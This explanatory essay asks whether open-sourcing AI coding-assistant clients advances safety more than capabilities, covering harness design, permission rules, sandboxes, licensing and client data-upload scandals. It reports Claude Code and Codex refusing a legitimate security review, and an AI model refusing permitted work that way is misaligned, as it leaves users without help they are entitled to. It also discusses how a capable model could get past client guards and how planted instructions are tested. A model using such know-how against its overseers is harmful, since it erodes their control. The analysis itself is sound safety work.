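# Does open-sourcing AI coding assistants advance safety more than capabilities?

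## What a coding assistant's client does and what releasing it means

An AI coding assistant is software that writes, edits and tests program code at a user's request. It has two parts, a language model and a client. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, where it produces text and selects the next action. The client runs on the user's machine, sends the model the relevant files and carries out the actions it selects. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code all work this way. Their makers keep these models closed, but some have published the client's source code, and it isn't obvious whether people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI should welcome that.

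In June 2023 a developer at Microsoft asked on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, whether Microsoft should open-source the GitHub Copilot extension if the aim is to advance safety more than capabilities. The question was only about the extension, which runs inside the user's editor, and not the service behind it. The developer leaned towards keeping the code closed but was unsure. Better coding assistants might speed up the building of more powerful AI, but publishing the extension would let other engineers read its internals and add guards and tests.

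In 2023, Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines of code, which the programmer accepted or ignored. Current assistants work through a task over many steps and run commands as they go. The client therefore does much more than it did in 2023, and a company that publishes its client releases much more.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user opens a project and types "fix this failing test".

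The client starts by assembling a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. Most of it has nothing to do with the test, and the user's four words come at the end. In *openai/codex*, a blog post from the day OpenAI released Codex, Willison (2025) reproduced the opening of that client's standing instructions. According to them, the model is working inside a terminal-based coding assistant, can issue commands and apply changes to files, and should be "precise, safe, and helpful". Clients add descriptions of the available tools and any notes that the project's owners keep for coding agents, often in a file named AGENTS.md. Some also add facts about the state of the project. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source of eleven such systems for *Harness Engineering*, found that the French company Mistral's client, Mistral Vibe, includes the recent history of changes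 to the code.

The client sends all this to the model. The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. Some of the text is for the user, and some is a tool call, a structured message that names one of the client's tools and supplies details such as the exact command to run. Here a sensible first call would run the test to see how it fails.

Before acting on the call, the client checks it against its permission rules. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's client, in which the model outputs a call to run `pnpm test`, a common way to run a JavaScript project's tests. The client pauses the turn until the user chooses one of three answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands that start this way, or no.

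If the answer is yes, the client runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, so the prompt now contains the error message. The model may respond with a call to read the file at fault, then one to edit it, then one to run the test again. The client checks each call, runs it and returns the result in the same way. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built a deliberately minimal client, Mini-SWE-agent, whose loop takes about twenty lines of Python to query the model, execute its call, append the result and repeat.

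In most clients the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, for example with a message that the test now passes. Several clients add their own rules for stopping. Google's Gemini CLI (command-line interface), which the user runs by typing in a terminal, stops after 100 turns by default, or earlier if it detects five identical tool calls. Hermes, from Nous Research, rejects a final answer if the model has changed code during the turn without producing new evidence that the code works.

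Every effect on the user's machine therefore passes through the client. Whoever controls the client's code decides what information reaches the model and which of its requests take effect. This makes the client a natural place for guards, meaning anything that limits or checks what the model may do. Controlling the client does not give control over the model's abilities, which come from training.

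### The seven parts of a harness

Developers call the working core of a client its harness, and a model and a harness together make a coding agent. Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven parts and report that the developers of every system they studied made some choice about each part, even if the choice was to leave it out. The eleven systems range from Mini-SWE-agent, with a core of about 100 lines, to Codex, with about 1.1 million lines. OpenHands, Aider, Pi and Hermes, which also appear below, are open-source projects.

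| Part | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent loop | Alternates between querying the model and carrying out actions; handles failures and stopping | Mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop around one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of events that users can replay or branch, with actions running in parallel |
| Model connection | Assembles the prompt and speaks the model provider's protocol | Mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one template | Hermes: five purpose-built connections and 29 provider profiles |
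| Tools | Defines and executes the actions open to the model, above all file editing | Mini-SWE-agent: a command line and nothing else | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which load only on demand |
| Memory and context | Fits the conversation into the amount of text the model can take; keeps knowledge between sessions | Mini-SWE-agent: an ever-growing message list | Codex: a background agent that extracts and consolidates notes from past sessions |
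| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what the client forbids; isolates commands | Mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and number of steps | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and isolation by the operating system |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none, by design | Claude Code: agents that start other agents |
| Extensibility | Lets users and other companies add abilities | Mini-SWE-agent: accepts any Python component of the right shape | Pi: almost everything is an extension; Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

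According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the code in the large systems serves safety, convenience and extensibility rather than finishing programming tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode, the dedicated coding agent with the most stars on GitHub, consists of its user interfaces. Releasing a client therefore publishes code written for many purposes, and a million lines of it may contain much that interests a security engineer but little that would help anyone build a stronger agent.

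Safety and permissions bear most directly on the 2023 question, and the eleven systems differ widely in how they handle them. Codex has four layers. The first is a set of policy rules that sorts commands by their opening words into those that run freely, those that need the user's approval and those that the client blocks. One sample rule allows `git status`, a harmless query about the state of the project, and includes a test that it does not also match `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. The second layer is hooks, which let users add checks before or after an action. The third is a separate model session that can review the exact action when a command would normally need approval. The client treats a timeout or a malformed verdict from this review as a refusal. The fourth is a sandbox, a restriction enforced by the operating system, which on Linux can make the disk read-only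 outside approved folders and cut off the network.

Other makers have chosen differently. By default, OpenCode permits nearly everything inside the project folder and asks for approval only in special cases, such as access to files elsewhere or to `.env` files, where programmers often store passwords. Hermes blocks twelve patterns of disastrous command, including one that erases the whole disk, even in the mode that skips its usual approvals. Pi has no sandbox because, according to its documentation, users could easily mistake a partial one for a real security boundary.

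Across all eleven, Barbaste and colleagues found no system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The prompts do restrict operational hazards, such as destructive commands and careless handling of secrets. OpenCode's default prompt comes closest to a rule on refusals. It tells the model to keep any refusal short and not to preach about the reasons, but gives no grounds for refusing. Protection against malicious users comes entirely from the model's training and whatever the provider enforces on its own servers. So a person who reads a published client to learn how to get past those protections will find almost nothing about them, and outsiders cannot strengthen them by improving the client's code.

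### What a released client leaves out

A released client contains the loop, the tool definitions, the permission logic and usually the prompts. It does not contain the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds), the training data, or the filters and monitoring that a provider runs on its servers. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026), an OpenAI post for developers, similarly says that the harness and the means of connecting to it are open, while "model access and managed services remain separate".

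A person with the full source of Codex still needs permission to use OpenAI's models. Users of closed clients also need the model maker's permission. According to Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code, most versions require a subscription or a developer account. As long as the model stays on its maker's servers, the maker can refuse service to an account, even if the client is freely available.

That control covers only the maker's own model. OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-agent all connect through a shared library that gives access to more than 100 models from different companies. A programmer with the source code of a single-provider client can in principle rewrite its model connection to do the same. The resulting agent is only as capable as the model it uses.

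Some of what determines the client's behaviour can also stay on the server after release. Codex has a separate set of instructions for each generation of OpenAI's models. Early versions built these into the program. The July 2026 version that Barbaste and colleagues examined downloads them from a catalogue that OpenAI maintains, and keeps a bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change the agent's instructions, and some of its tool settings, without publishing new client code. An outsider who audits the repository learns how the client works but may not see the instructions it will use later.

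### Open source, source-available and open weights

Software is open source if its licence lets anyone read, change, use and redistribute the code. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which most of the clients below use, both grant these rights and require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights.

The public can read source-available code but does not receive those rights. People often confuse it with open-source code because a GitHub repository looks much the same in either case. The difference matters for safety work because an engineer who can read a source-available client may find a flaw in its permission checks and report it, but cannot lawfully publish a corrected version without the owner's consent. Of the two things the Microsoft developer hoped for, reading the internals requires only visible code, but adding guards and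 sharing the result requires a licence.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, retrain it and remove its safety training without the maker's knowledge. Publishing a client permits none of this. Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance release open-weight models along with their own open clients, while OpenAI offers an open client for models that it keeps closed.

### Which clients are open

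Microsoft answered part of the 2023 question on 30 June 2025, when it published the newer, more agent-like Copilot Chat extension for its code editor, VS Code, under the MIT licence. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) announced the release, which covered the agent mode, the system prompts, the context that the extension sends to the model and the usage data that it collects. The original Copilot extension, which supplies the inline completions and is the one most people would have had in mind in June 2023, stayed closed at that point, although Microsoft planned to move its functions into the open one over the following months. heise's *Microsoft releases GitHub coding assistant for VS Code* reported the same division.

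Willison recorded the release of Codex CLI on 16 April 2025, named its Apache 2 licence and contrasted it with Claude Code on this point. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, a news report from the same day, also called Codex CLI open source. *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of how OpenAI took Codex apart into separate products, dates the later release of a toolkit for building Codex into other programs to October 2025, and that of the App Server, which lets other applications drive the whole harness, to February 2026. Chen wrote that February that the App Server's source was already in the public repository. *OpenAI opens Codex Harness under Apache-2.0 on August 20* (Reed, 2026) places the opening of Codex in August 2026, sixteen months late. The likeliest explanation is Bonamy and Choi's post of 14 August, which promoted the open harness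 as a base for other companies' products but announced no change of licence.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, published version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness under the MIT licence on 13 August 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek Harness预览版来了 AI编程工具要打响开源之战？* (2026). TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) presented it as a rival to one of Anthropic's agent products. Nearly every part of the harness is a replaceable plugin, including the sandbox and the loop, and DeepSeek states that a log records all of the model's input. By October, DeepSeek had moved it to a public preview and still described it as open source.

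Google, by contrast, is replacing an open-source client with one whose source it has not published. Gemini CLI carries the Apache 2.0 licence, but in May 2026 Google announced a move to a successor, Antigravity CLI. On 18 June it ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers but kept it for business customers with an eligible licence. The Gemini CLI code remains free for anyone to use.

Claude Code is the case where secondary sources disagree. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Code Source on GitHub* says Anthropic's public repository shows the full codebase. Morph's *Is Claude Code Open Source?* also treats the code as open to inspection, but notes that the repository's licence file reserves all rights and refers users to Anthropic's commercial terms. The two agree on the licence, and Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page carries the same "All rights reserved" notice, so Claude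 Code is not open source.

It is doubtful that Claude Code is even source-available. Barbaste and colleagues needed the actual harness code and used a copy that had circulated since an accidental exposure in March 2026. In July, that was still the newest source they could get. They also mention another study of coding agents that excluded Claude Code because its source was not published. Researchers would hardly have relied on an accidentally exposed copy if the official repository contained the full code. The repository does have public issues and releases, which probably led to the confusion.

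| Client | Maker | State of the client's source | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Open, Apache 2.0 | Since 16 April 2025 | Willison |
| Copilot Chat | Microsoft | Open, MIT | Since 30 June 2025 | VS Code |
| Copilot inline completions | Microsoft | Closed, with a plan to open the functions | As of 30 June 2025 | VS Code |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Open, Apache 2.0 | As of July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
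| Antigravity CLI | Google | Closed | As of July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | Open | As of July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral | Developed in the open | As of July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | Open, MIT | Since 13 August 2026 | 东方财富网 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Closed, all rights reserved | As of May 2026 | Anthropic |
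| Copilot CLI, Cursor CLI, Grok Build | GitHub, Anysphere, xAI | Closed | As of July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |

### Differential progress and the two senses of safety

The contrast between safety and capabilities in the 2023 question goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he argued that people have little hope of permanently preventing a feasible technology but can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, and called this differential technological development. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent groups could use it to attack.

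Differential progress in this sense means advancing protective technology faster, relative to dangerous technology, than would have happened otherwise. This is a demanding standard, because an act can help safety research and still fail it. For example, if publishing a client let researchers finish a safety method one month sooner, but also brought forward by two months the dangerous system that the method is meant to control, they would have one month less to spare. The effect of a release also depends on what would have happened without it. If engineers could already learn the same things from another open client, publishing one more would do little for either safety or capabilities.

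"Safety" covers two aims that discussions of coding assistants often conflate. One is product security, which protects the tool's users and their data from attacks and accidents. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists typical fixes from the summer of 2026. One fixed a flaw that let the file tools read or write outside the folder the user had approved if a link changed after the permission check. Another fixed search tools that failed to apply a rule against reading certain files when they reached those files through a link. Both fixes matter to anyone who uses the program on confidential code.

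Catastrophic-risk safety is work that lowers the chance of powerful AI causing large-scale, irreversible harm. It includes research on whether a model would deceive its developers, and on how to keep control of a model that does. This is what "safety" means in the 2023 question, because the worry was that better tools would bring dangerous AI sooner.

The two aims overlap in places. A sandbox that blocks network access limits what an agent can do after it reads instructions an attacker planted in a web page, and it would also hinder a model that was working against its operators without any attacker involved. But a safeguard in the client works only while the user leaves it in place. Gemini CLI has an official YOLO mode that approves every action without asking, and anyone can delete a check from an open client's source code. A safeguard meant to restrain the user has to run where the user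 cannot edit it, which for a closed model means the provider's servers.

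## The case for release: outsiders can inspect, test and add guards

The Microsoft developer's question on LessWrong drew two answers, and the one dated 30 June 2023 began "Short answer: Yes." Its writer argued that thousands more people can and will review open-source code, each with a slightly different approach. The writer reasoned that obscure flaws are therefore found sooner, and can be fixed sooner, than in a program that outsiders cannot freely examine. This "many eyes" argument goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

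This argument addresses safety but not capabilities. Reviewers will also fix flaws that make a coding assistant slow or unhelpful, so more review could improve capabilities too. A stronger argument would have to identify work that helps safety in particular and explain why the maker can't do it alone.

Computer security researchers have long had an answer to the second part. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that attackers can find flaws in closed code fairly quickly without the source, using tools that expose how a finished program works. It adds that only the maker can release a patch, often weeks or months after the discovery, if at all, and that users have little means of judging the program's security for themselves. If this is right, secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers. The argument seems to apply to coding assistants, since outsiders had already reverse-engineered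 Copilot's internals by the time the developer asked the question.

Outsiders who have a client's source code can improve safety by finding flaws in its guards, adding their own, building realistic tests of the whole agent, and checking what data leaves the user's machine.

### Finding flaws in guards

Guards are code, and like other code they contain mistakes. Suppose a client lets the model run any command that starts with `find` without asking the user, because `find` searches for files. If the command ends in `-delete`, it also deletes whatever it finds. A security researcher who can read the permission rules may notice this within minutes. A researcher who can't read them has to infer them by trying commands and seeing which ones trigger an approval prompt.

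Most of the people who inspect and test these assistants are security researchers, or engineers at companies deciding whether to give the tool access to their code. They need to see the permission logic, the sandbox settings and the code that splits a command into its parts. They normally report a flaw to the maker privately, and the fix reaches users with the next update. If the maker is slow, an open-source licence lets someone else publish a corrected version, though it helps only the users who hear of it and switch.

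AI agents can now do much of the work of reading code. Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, described how the team behind OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office work, routinely asks agents to review its security. For one review, the team tried Claude Code and Codex. Both refused, though Codex first mapped out possible attacks. The team then used OpenWorker itself with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Ng concluded that open harnesses, as well as open models, make software more secure. The episode is better evidence for the claim about models, because clients' prompts contain almost nothing about refusals, so the refusals probably came from the models. The open harness helped mainly because the team could connect it to a model that would do the review.

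### Adding new guards

A company that builds an agent into its own product knows things that the client's maker does not, such as which actions cost money or are hard to undo. Bonamy and Choi describe Relay, a sample application in which Codex works beside a dashboard of fictional shipments. The agent can look up data and compare ways of rescuing a delayed shipment, but a person must approve any rebooking.

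Relay gets this guard through Codex's interface for other applications, so Relay's developers did not have to rewrite the harness. Access to the source code matters more when a guard has to be built deeper into the harness. For example, to enforce a rule that cuts off the network once the agent has read a file of passwords, a developer has to find the point in the loop that every tool call passes through, keep a record there of what the agent has read, and connect that record to the sandbox.

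The maker largely determines whether other users get the new guard. If the maker merges it into the official version, everyone who updates gets it. xAI publishes Grok Build under an open-source licence but does not accept code from outsiders, so an outsider's improved permission check would reach only people who install a modified copy.

Makers have some reason to be cautious about guards written by outsiders. Researchers traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them, and found that a change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to the code. Most outsiders who offer a guard will be new to the code, and a faulty guard can be worse than none if users rely on it.

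### Building realistic tests of agents

An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, tools and permission rules as well as its model, so a safety researcher who tests the model in a home-made harness may learn little about the product people use. With the client's source code, the researcher can run the real harness and change one part at a time. For example, the researcher could plant a hostile instruction in a project's documentation and run the same task a hundred times with an automatic approval reviewer on and a hundred times with it off. If the agent carries out the instruction much less often with the reviewer on, the reviewer is probably the reason.

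When GitHub open-sourced Copilot for Eclipse, its assistant for the Eclipse code editor, it listed much of the necessary material. Readers can see the system prompts, how the plugin handles context and tool calls, and how the multi-step agent mode works. Microsoft also promised to publish the infrastructure it uses to test prompts for the VS Code extension. According to the VS Code team, prompt changes are especially hard to test because language models are random, and outside contributors needed a way to check that their changes passed. Safety researchers could add tests for dangerous behaviour to the same infrastructure.

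A test result helps users less directly than a patch does, because someone has to act on it. The maker may respond by changing the prompt or the guard, retraining the model, or running the new test before every release. Customers can use published results to choose between clients or to switch off a risky feature. Results may go out of date quickly. Codex, for example, downloads some of its instructions from OpenAI's catalogue, so a careful tester has to record which instructions the agent received.

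### Checking what the client sends

Two scandals in 2026 show what this kind of checking can achieve, and how much of it people can do without the source.

In July a researcher known as cereblab captured the network traffic of xAI's Grok Build. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes the findings. The researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files, but the client still uploaded the entire project with its history. The upload included a file the agent had been instructed not to open. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in another test the client sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The uploads then appeared to stop without users installing an update, which suggests that xAI (SpaceXAI in the Axios report) changed something on its servers.

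xAI published the client's source under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July, although Barbaste and colleagues still list Grok Build as closed in their survey from that month. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, examined the code within hours. The routines for uploading to Google's cloud were still there, but a central function now returned a fixed error message instead of sending anything.

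ZCode, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed in September. A developer who writes as ferstar found a 313-megabyte encrypted file while freeing up disk space. ferstar took the client apart and worked out that it was packing whole projects, with their full history, for upload to cloud storage (*Inside ZCode*, 2026). This archive covered 42,411 files from a commercial project, and the client had tried and failed to upload it 564 times. Only the company's server held the decryption key, so the user could not open the archive. The client kept packing and uploading even with the two settings that looked as if they would prevent it switched off. One controlled only whether Z.ai used the data for training, and the other only whether its servers indexed it, as 林 and 郑 explain in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*.

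Z.ai apologised and published ZCode's source on 21 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone. But the repository contained only two commits (recorded sets of changes), so readers could not trace when the upload feature appeared or how it developed.

Outsiders discovered both problems without the source, one from network traffic and the other by reverse engineering. The later publication of the source made it easier to confirm the repair. If the code had been open from the start, someone might have spotted the upload routine before it sent anything, or the makers might have hesitated to include it. Both seem plausible, but neither case shows whether they would have happened.

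This route depends mostly on privacy-minded users and corporate security teams. They need all the code that opens network connections. They also need build instructions, so that they can compile the program themselves instead of trusting that the maker's download matches the published source. Other users benefit when these people publish a warning, block the connection on a company network or pressure the maker into fixing the problem. Inspecting the client code cannot reveal what happens to data after it reaches the maker's servers. Axios noted that it was unclear how xAI's customers could verify the promised deletion. Z.ai had two outside bodies inspect its cloud storage, and Stan reports that one found it empty and the other found that the storage area no longer existed.

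### The reasons makers gave

When Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would open-source Copilot Chat, the VS Code team gave five reasons, two of which concern safety. Users had asked what data AI editors collect, and they could check this in the source code. Attackers were also increasingly targeting AI developer tools, and outside reports had helped the team find and fix security problems quickly.

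The other three reasons are mainly commercial. Better models had reduced the need for "secret sauce" prompting, and the most popular interface designs had become common to all editors, so Microsoft had less to lose by releasing the code. The third reason was that developers of other extensions found it hard to build, debug and test their products without the source. Easier testing could also help safety, but Microsoft presented it as a service to extension developers. When the code came out that June, the team described its primary motivation as "community-driven innovation and increasing data transparency", according to *Microsoft Frees the VS Code GitHub Copilot Chat Extension*. GitHub gave nearly the same reasons for releasing the Eclipse plugin's code.

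OpenAI's case for its open harness is more commercial still. Bonamy and Choi write that developers can inspect the layer between their application and the model, understand how it behaves and adapt it to their product. This layer enforces the sandbox and approval policies, so inspecting it has some value for safety. But most of their post is about what customers can build, such as a tax-preparation pilot that handled 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by about a third. Google's *Gemini CLI* is more direct about security and says developers can inspect the code and "verify its security implications".

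These safety reasons all concern product security. The commercial motives do not reduce the benefits, but they mean that a maker can get much of what it wants from a release even if nobody reviews the guards.

### Whether more reviewers find flaws sooner

Schneier (2020) pointed out in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that an open licence makes code available for security evaluation but does not mean that anyone has evaluated it. Datamation's *the myth of open source security* gives an example from a developer of Mailman, a mailing-list manager. Mailman contained security holes for three years, until March 2000. According to the developer, anyone with a little security knowledge and a text-search tool could have found them in seconds. People downloaded and installed the program thousands of times in that period, and nobody reported the holes.

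Coding clients have more users, but few of them contribute code. OpenCode's *The open source AI coding agent* claims over 16 million developers a month and 950 contributors, about one for every 17,000 monthly users. Some people surely read the code without contributing, and many contributors never work on the guards.

Flaws last for years even in well-known projects. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects remain in the code for about four years on average before being fixed. The average was about two years for the Chromium browser and seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. If the four-year average applied to Codex, a typical flaw from its release in April 2025 would last until 2029.

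Long lifetimes do not refute the many-eyes argument, since flaws might survive even longer in closed software. One study compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, including the Firefox and Internet Explorer browsers and the MySQL and Oracle databases. It counted the vulnerabilities published in a US government database up to January 2009 that still had no known patch at the end of February.

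| Median across packages | Open source | Closed source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of published vulnerabilities, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of vulnerabilities without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

All three figures favour open source, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). The study concluded that the vendor's own policy mattered more than whether the code was open. Microsoft, for example, had left 4% of the vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched but about two-thirds of those in its internet programs. But the study covered only 17 packages, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for open source. It also counted only published vulnerabilities, and people may find and publish more in software they examine more closely.

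There is better evidence that openness speeds up repair after someone finds a flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from a US computer emergency centre and the security site SecurityFocus, and found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source vendors. Public disclosure of a vulnerability also multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Anyone can disclose a flaw in closed software too, so part of this benefit does not depend on publishing the source.

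Reviewers' security experience may matter more than their number. In a study of 159,254 code reviews for Chromium, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after adjusting for file size. Risky files may attract more reviewers, so this does not show that extra reviewers do harm. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. A few people with security experience looking at the permission code would probably help more than the "thousands of extra pairs of eyes" in the 2023 answer.

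All of this research predates AI agents that can read a large codebase in an afternoon. Willison used Claude Code to explore Grok Build's 844,530 lines on the day they were released. Far more people can now take a first look at a large codebase, which weakens the objection that nobody reads open code. Attackers have the same agents, though, and Ng argues that they now find flaws faster than ever. Defenders benefit more than attackers only if makers fix reported flaws in time.

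### Does product security carry over to catastrophic risk?

Even if release makes clients more secure, it may do nothing about the danger behind the 2023 question. Z.ai protected its customers' projects when it removed the upload code from ZCode, but this did not make any model less likely to deceive its developers or easier to control. One commenter in the LessWrong thread could not imagine a situation in which the front end would need safety guards.

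That view was reasonable for an extension that suggested the next few lines of code. In a current agent, however, the client carries out the model's actions. Engineers who work on sandboxes, approvals and logs today are therefore practising on the same kind of barrier that would have to contain a stronger model with harmful aims. Finding the holes is also much safer while the models behind the barrier are not trying hard to get through it.

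The four kinds of work differ in how much they carry over to catastrophic-risk safety. Realistic tests probably carry over best. A test of how often an agent works around an approval prompt is relevant whatever the agent's reason for doing so. Guards vary. A sandbox works whatever the model's motive. A list of forbidden commands, like the one in Hermes, prevents accidents, but a capable model could write a short program that has the same effect as a command on the list. Whether fixing a flaw helps depends on which type of guard it was in. Checks on data collection carry over least because they mainly protect users from the maker, although a complete list of legitimate connections would make an unauthorised one easier to spot.

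The reply also assumes that the improved guards will be in place around the models that matter. An AI company may run its most capable models internally for months before release, and outsiders' work on the public client makes that internal use safer only if the company uses the same code or copies the improvements. Publication has another drawback if the model itself is the adversary, because a later model may have been trained on the guard's source code. A sound sandbox should withstand that, but a guard that works only because the model doesn't know about it would fail.

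So far, the reply rests on the similarity between the two problems. To test it directly, researchers could instruct a strong model to get past a client's guards from before and after a year of outside contributions, and compare how often it succeeds against each version.

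## The case against release: better coding tools speed up AI research

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread thought Microsoft should keep the extension closed. The commenter accepted that outside review would do some good, but argued that open-sourcing the extension would do more harm by speeding up dangerous kinds of AI research. Because that research involves creating and maintaining complex software, the commenter reasoned, anything that makes such software easier to build tends to leave humanity less time before AI research "wipes us out". The commenter said that faster hardware and better compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, have the same effect.

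A compiler helps everyone who writes software, including people who build advanced AI, so it can speed up AI research without anyone intending harm. The writer conceded that other things matter far more than coding tools, such as effective regulation of AI research or conditions that discourage bright young people from entering the field. The writer set these aside because Microsoft's decision would not affect them.

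As it stands, this is an argument against making good coding tools at all. Microsoft was selling Copilot in 2023 whether or not it published the extension's code. To count against publication, the argument needs four steps:

1. Publishing a client's source makes coding tools better than they would otherwise have been.
2. Better coding tools speed up software work.
3. Faster software work speeds up AI research.
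4. Faster AI research leaves less time for safety.

If any step fails, so does the argument. If a step holds only in part, less time is lost at the end.

### From published source to better tools

The first step assumes that outsiders will learn something from the code, or add something to it, that would not have reached coding tools anyway. Microsoft evidently hoped they would. *Microsoft Frees the VS Code GitHub Copilot Chat Extension* quotes the VS Code team as believing that AI features can thrive with the open-source community's help, as the editor itself had for a decade. Rival companies can also copy good ideas from the code, and hobbyists can experiment with it.

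Those experiments matter because a trick that works in a client can end up inside a model. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a LessWrong post in favour of open tools for thinking and writing with AI, includes an example in its comments. Someone playing with a language model found that it did better if it wrote out its reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. Roughly four years later, OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason this way by itself. The post's writer raised this example only after an exchange with a critic.

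The assumption was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now. A company that wants to see how a capable harness works can already read the code of Codex, OpenCode or DeepSeek Harness, so it learns less from each further release. Even in 2023, Copilot's internals weren't much of a secret, because people had reverse-engineered them. A better harness also improves a coding agent only to the extent that the agent's performance depends on the harness and not just the model.

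### From faster programming to faster research

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI companies rely on coding agents, but the share of code an agent writes does not measure how much faster the work gets done, since people may spend much of the time they save checking the code.

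Besides programming, AI researchers choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If they spend most of their time waiting for computers, faster programming only adds to the experiments waiting to run. Faster programming therefore speeds up research only if programming is one of the things slowing it down.

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. This finding supports the later steps of the argument, but it does not separate the contribution of clients from that of models, and it offers even less evidence of what publishing a client would add.

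According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An opponent of release can argue that publishing a client's code could also help rivals, because the code contains some of what its maker has learned about getting useful work out of a model. But METR does not say that the redactions included any client code.

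Suppose, using invented numbers, that programming takes 60% of the time in AI research and a release cuts programming time by 5%. The research as a whole then takes 3% less time, so if dangerous AI was two years away, it would arrive about three weeks sooner. This result depends heavily on how soon other toolmakers would have found the same improvements. If they would have found them within six months, the release speeds up only those six months of research, and dangerous AI arrives five or six days sooner.

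### Why faster research may leave less time for safety

The last step assumes that safety work can't speed up by the same amount. Faster programming does not speed up lawmaking, public debate or international agreements. So even if coding tools helped safety research as much as capabilities research, governments would have less time to prepare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He thinks slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and Amodei believes that one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical levels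 of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

If Amodei is right, the reason given in the 2023 answer was the right kind, but it was given too early. A release that only brought every later stage forward by a week would have done little harm, because researchers would still have had just as long to study the more capable models. A release would have done more harm if the improved tools were still speeding up research once those models existed.

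The cyborg post takes a more favourable view of earlier progress. By "cyborg" tools, its writer means software that helps a person work closely with an AI. The writer worries about "discourse lag", in which public discussion of AI trails behind what AI can already do, and gives a rough formula for it:

discourse lag = model capability × (amplification from the best possible interface − amplification from the current interface)

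On this view, if ordinary interfaces are poor, people underestimate the models and prepare too little. Better open tools would let the public see what the models can do before someone else exploits the gap between the models' abilities and what people expect of them. The critic in the comments replied that some people who see a powerful AI will want to build one, and that it takes only one sufficiently capable group to cause a catastrophe. The critic would rather keep such tools, and AI assistants generally, from becoming widely available. The writer answered that the gap would eventually close anyway, and the critic agreed but wanted to delay it.

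This disagreement depends on how people respond to what they see, and neither side offered much evidence. The formula also allows for a large contribution from the client. If the contribution is large, openness is informative, but it is also dangerous because a good client helps AI developers more as well.

### Which research contains more code?

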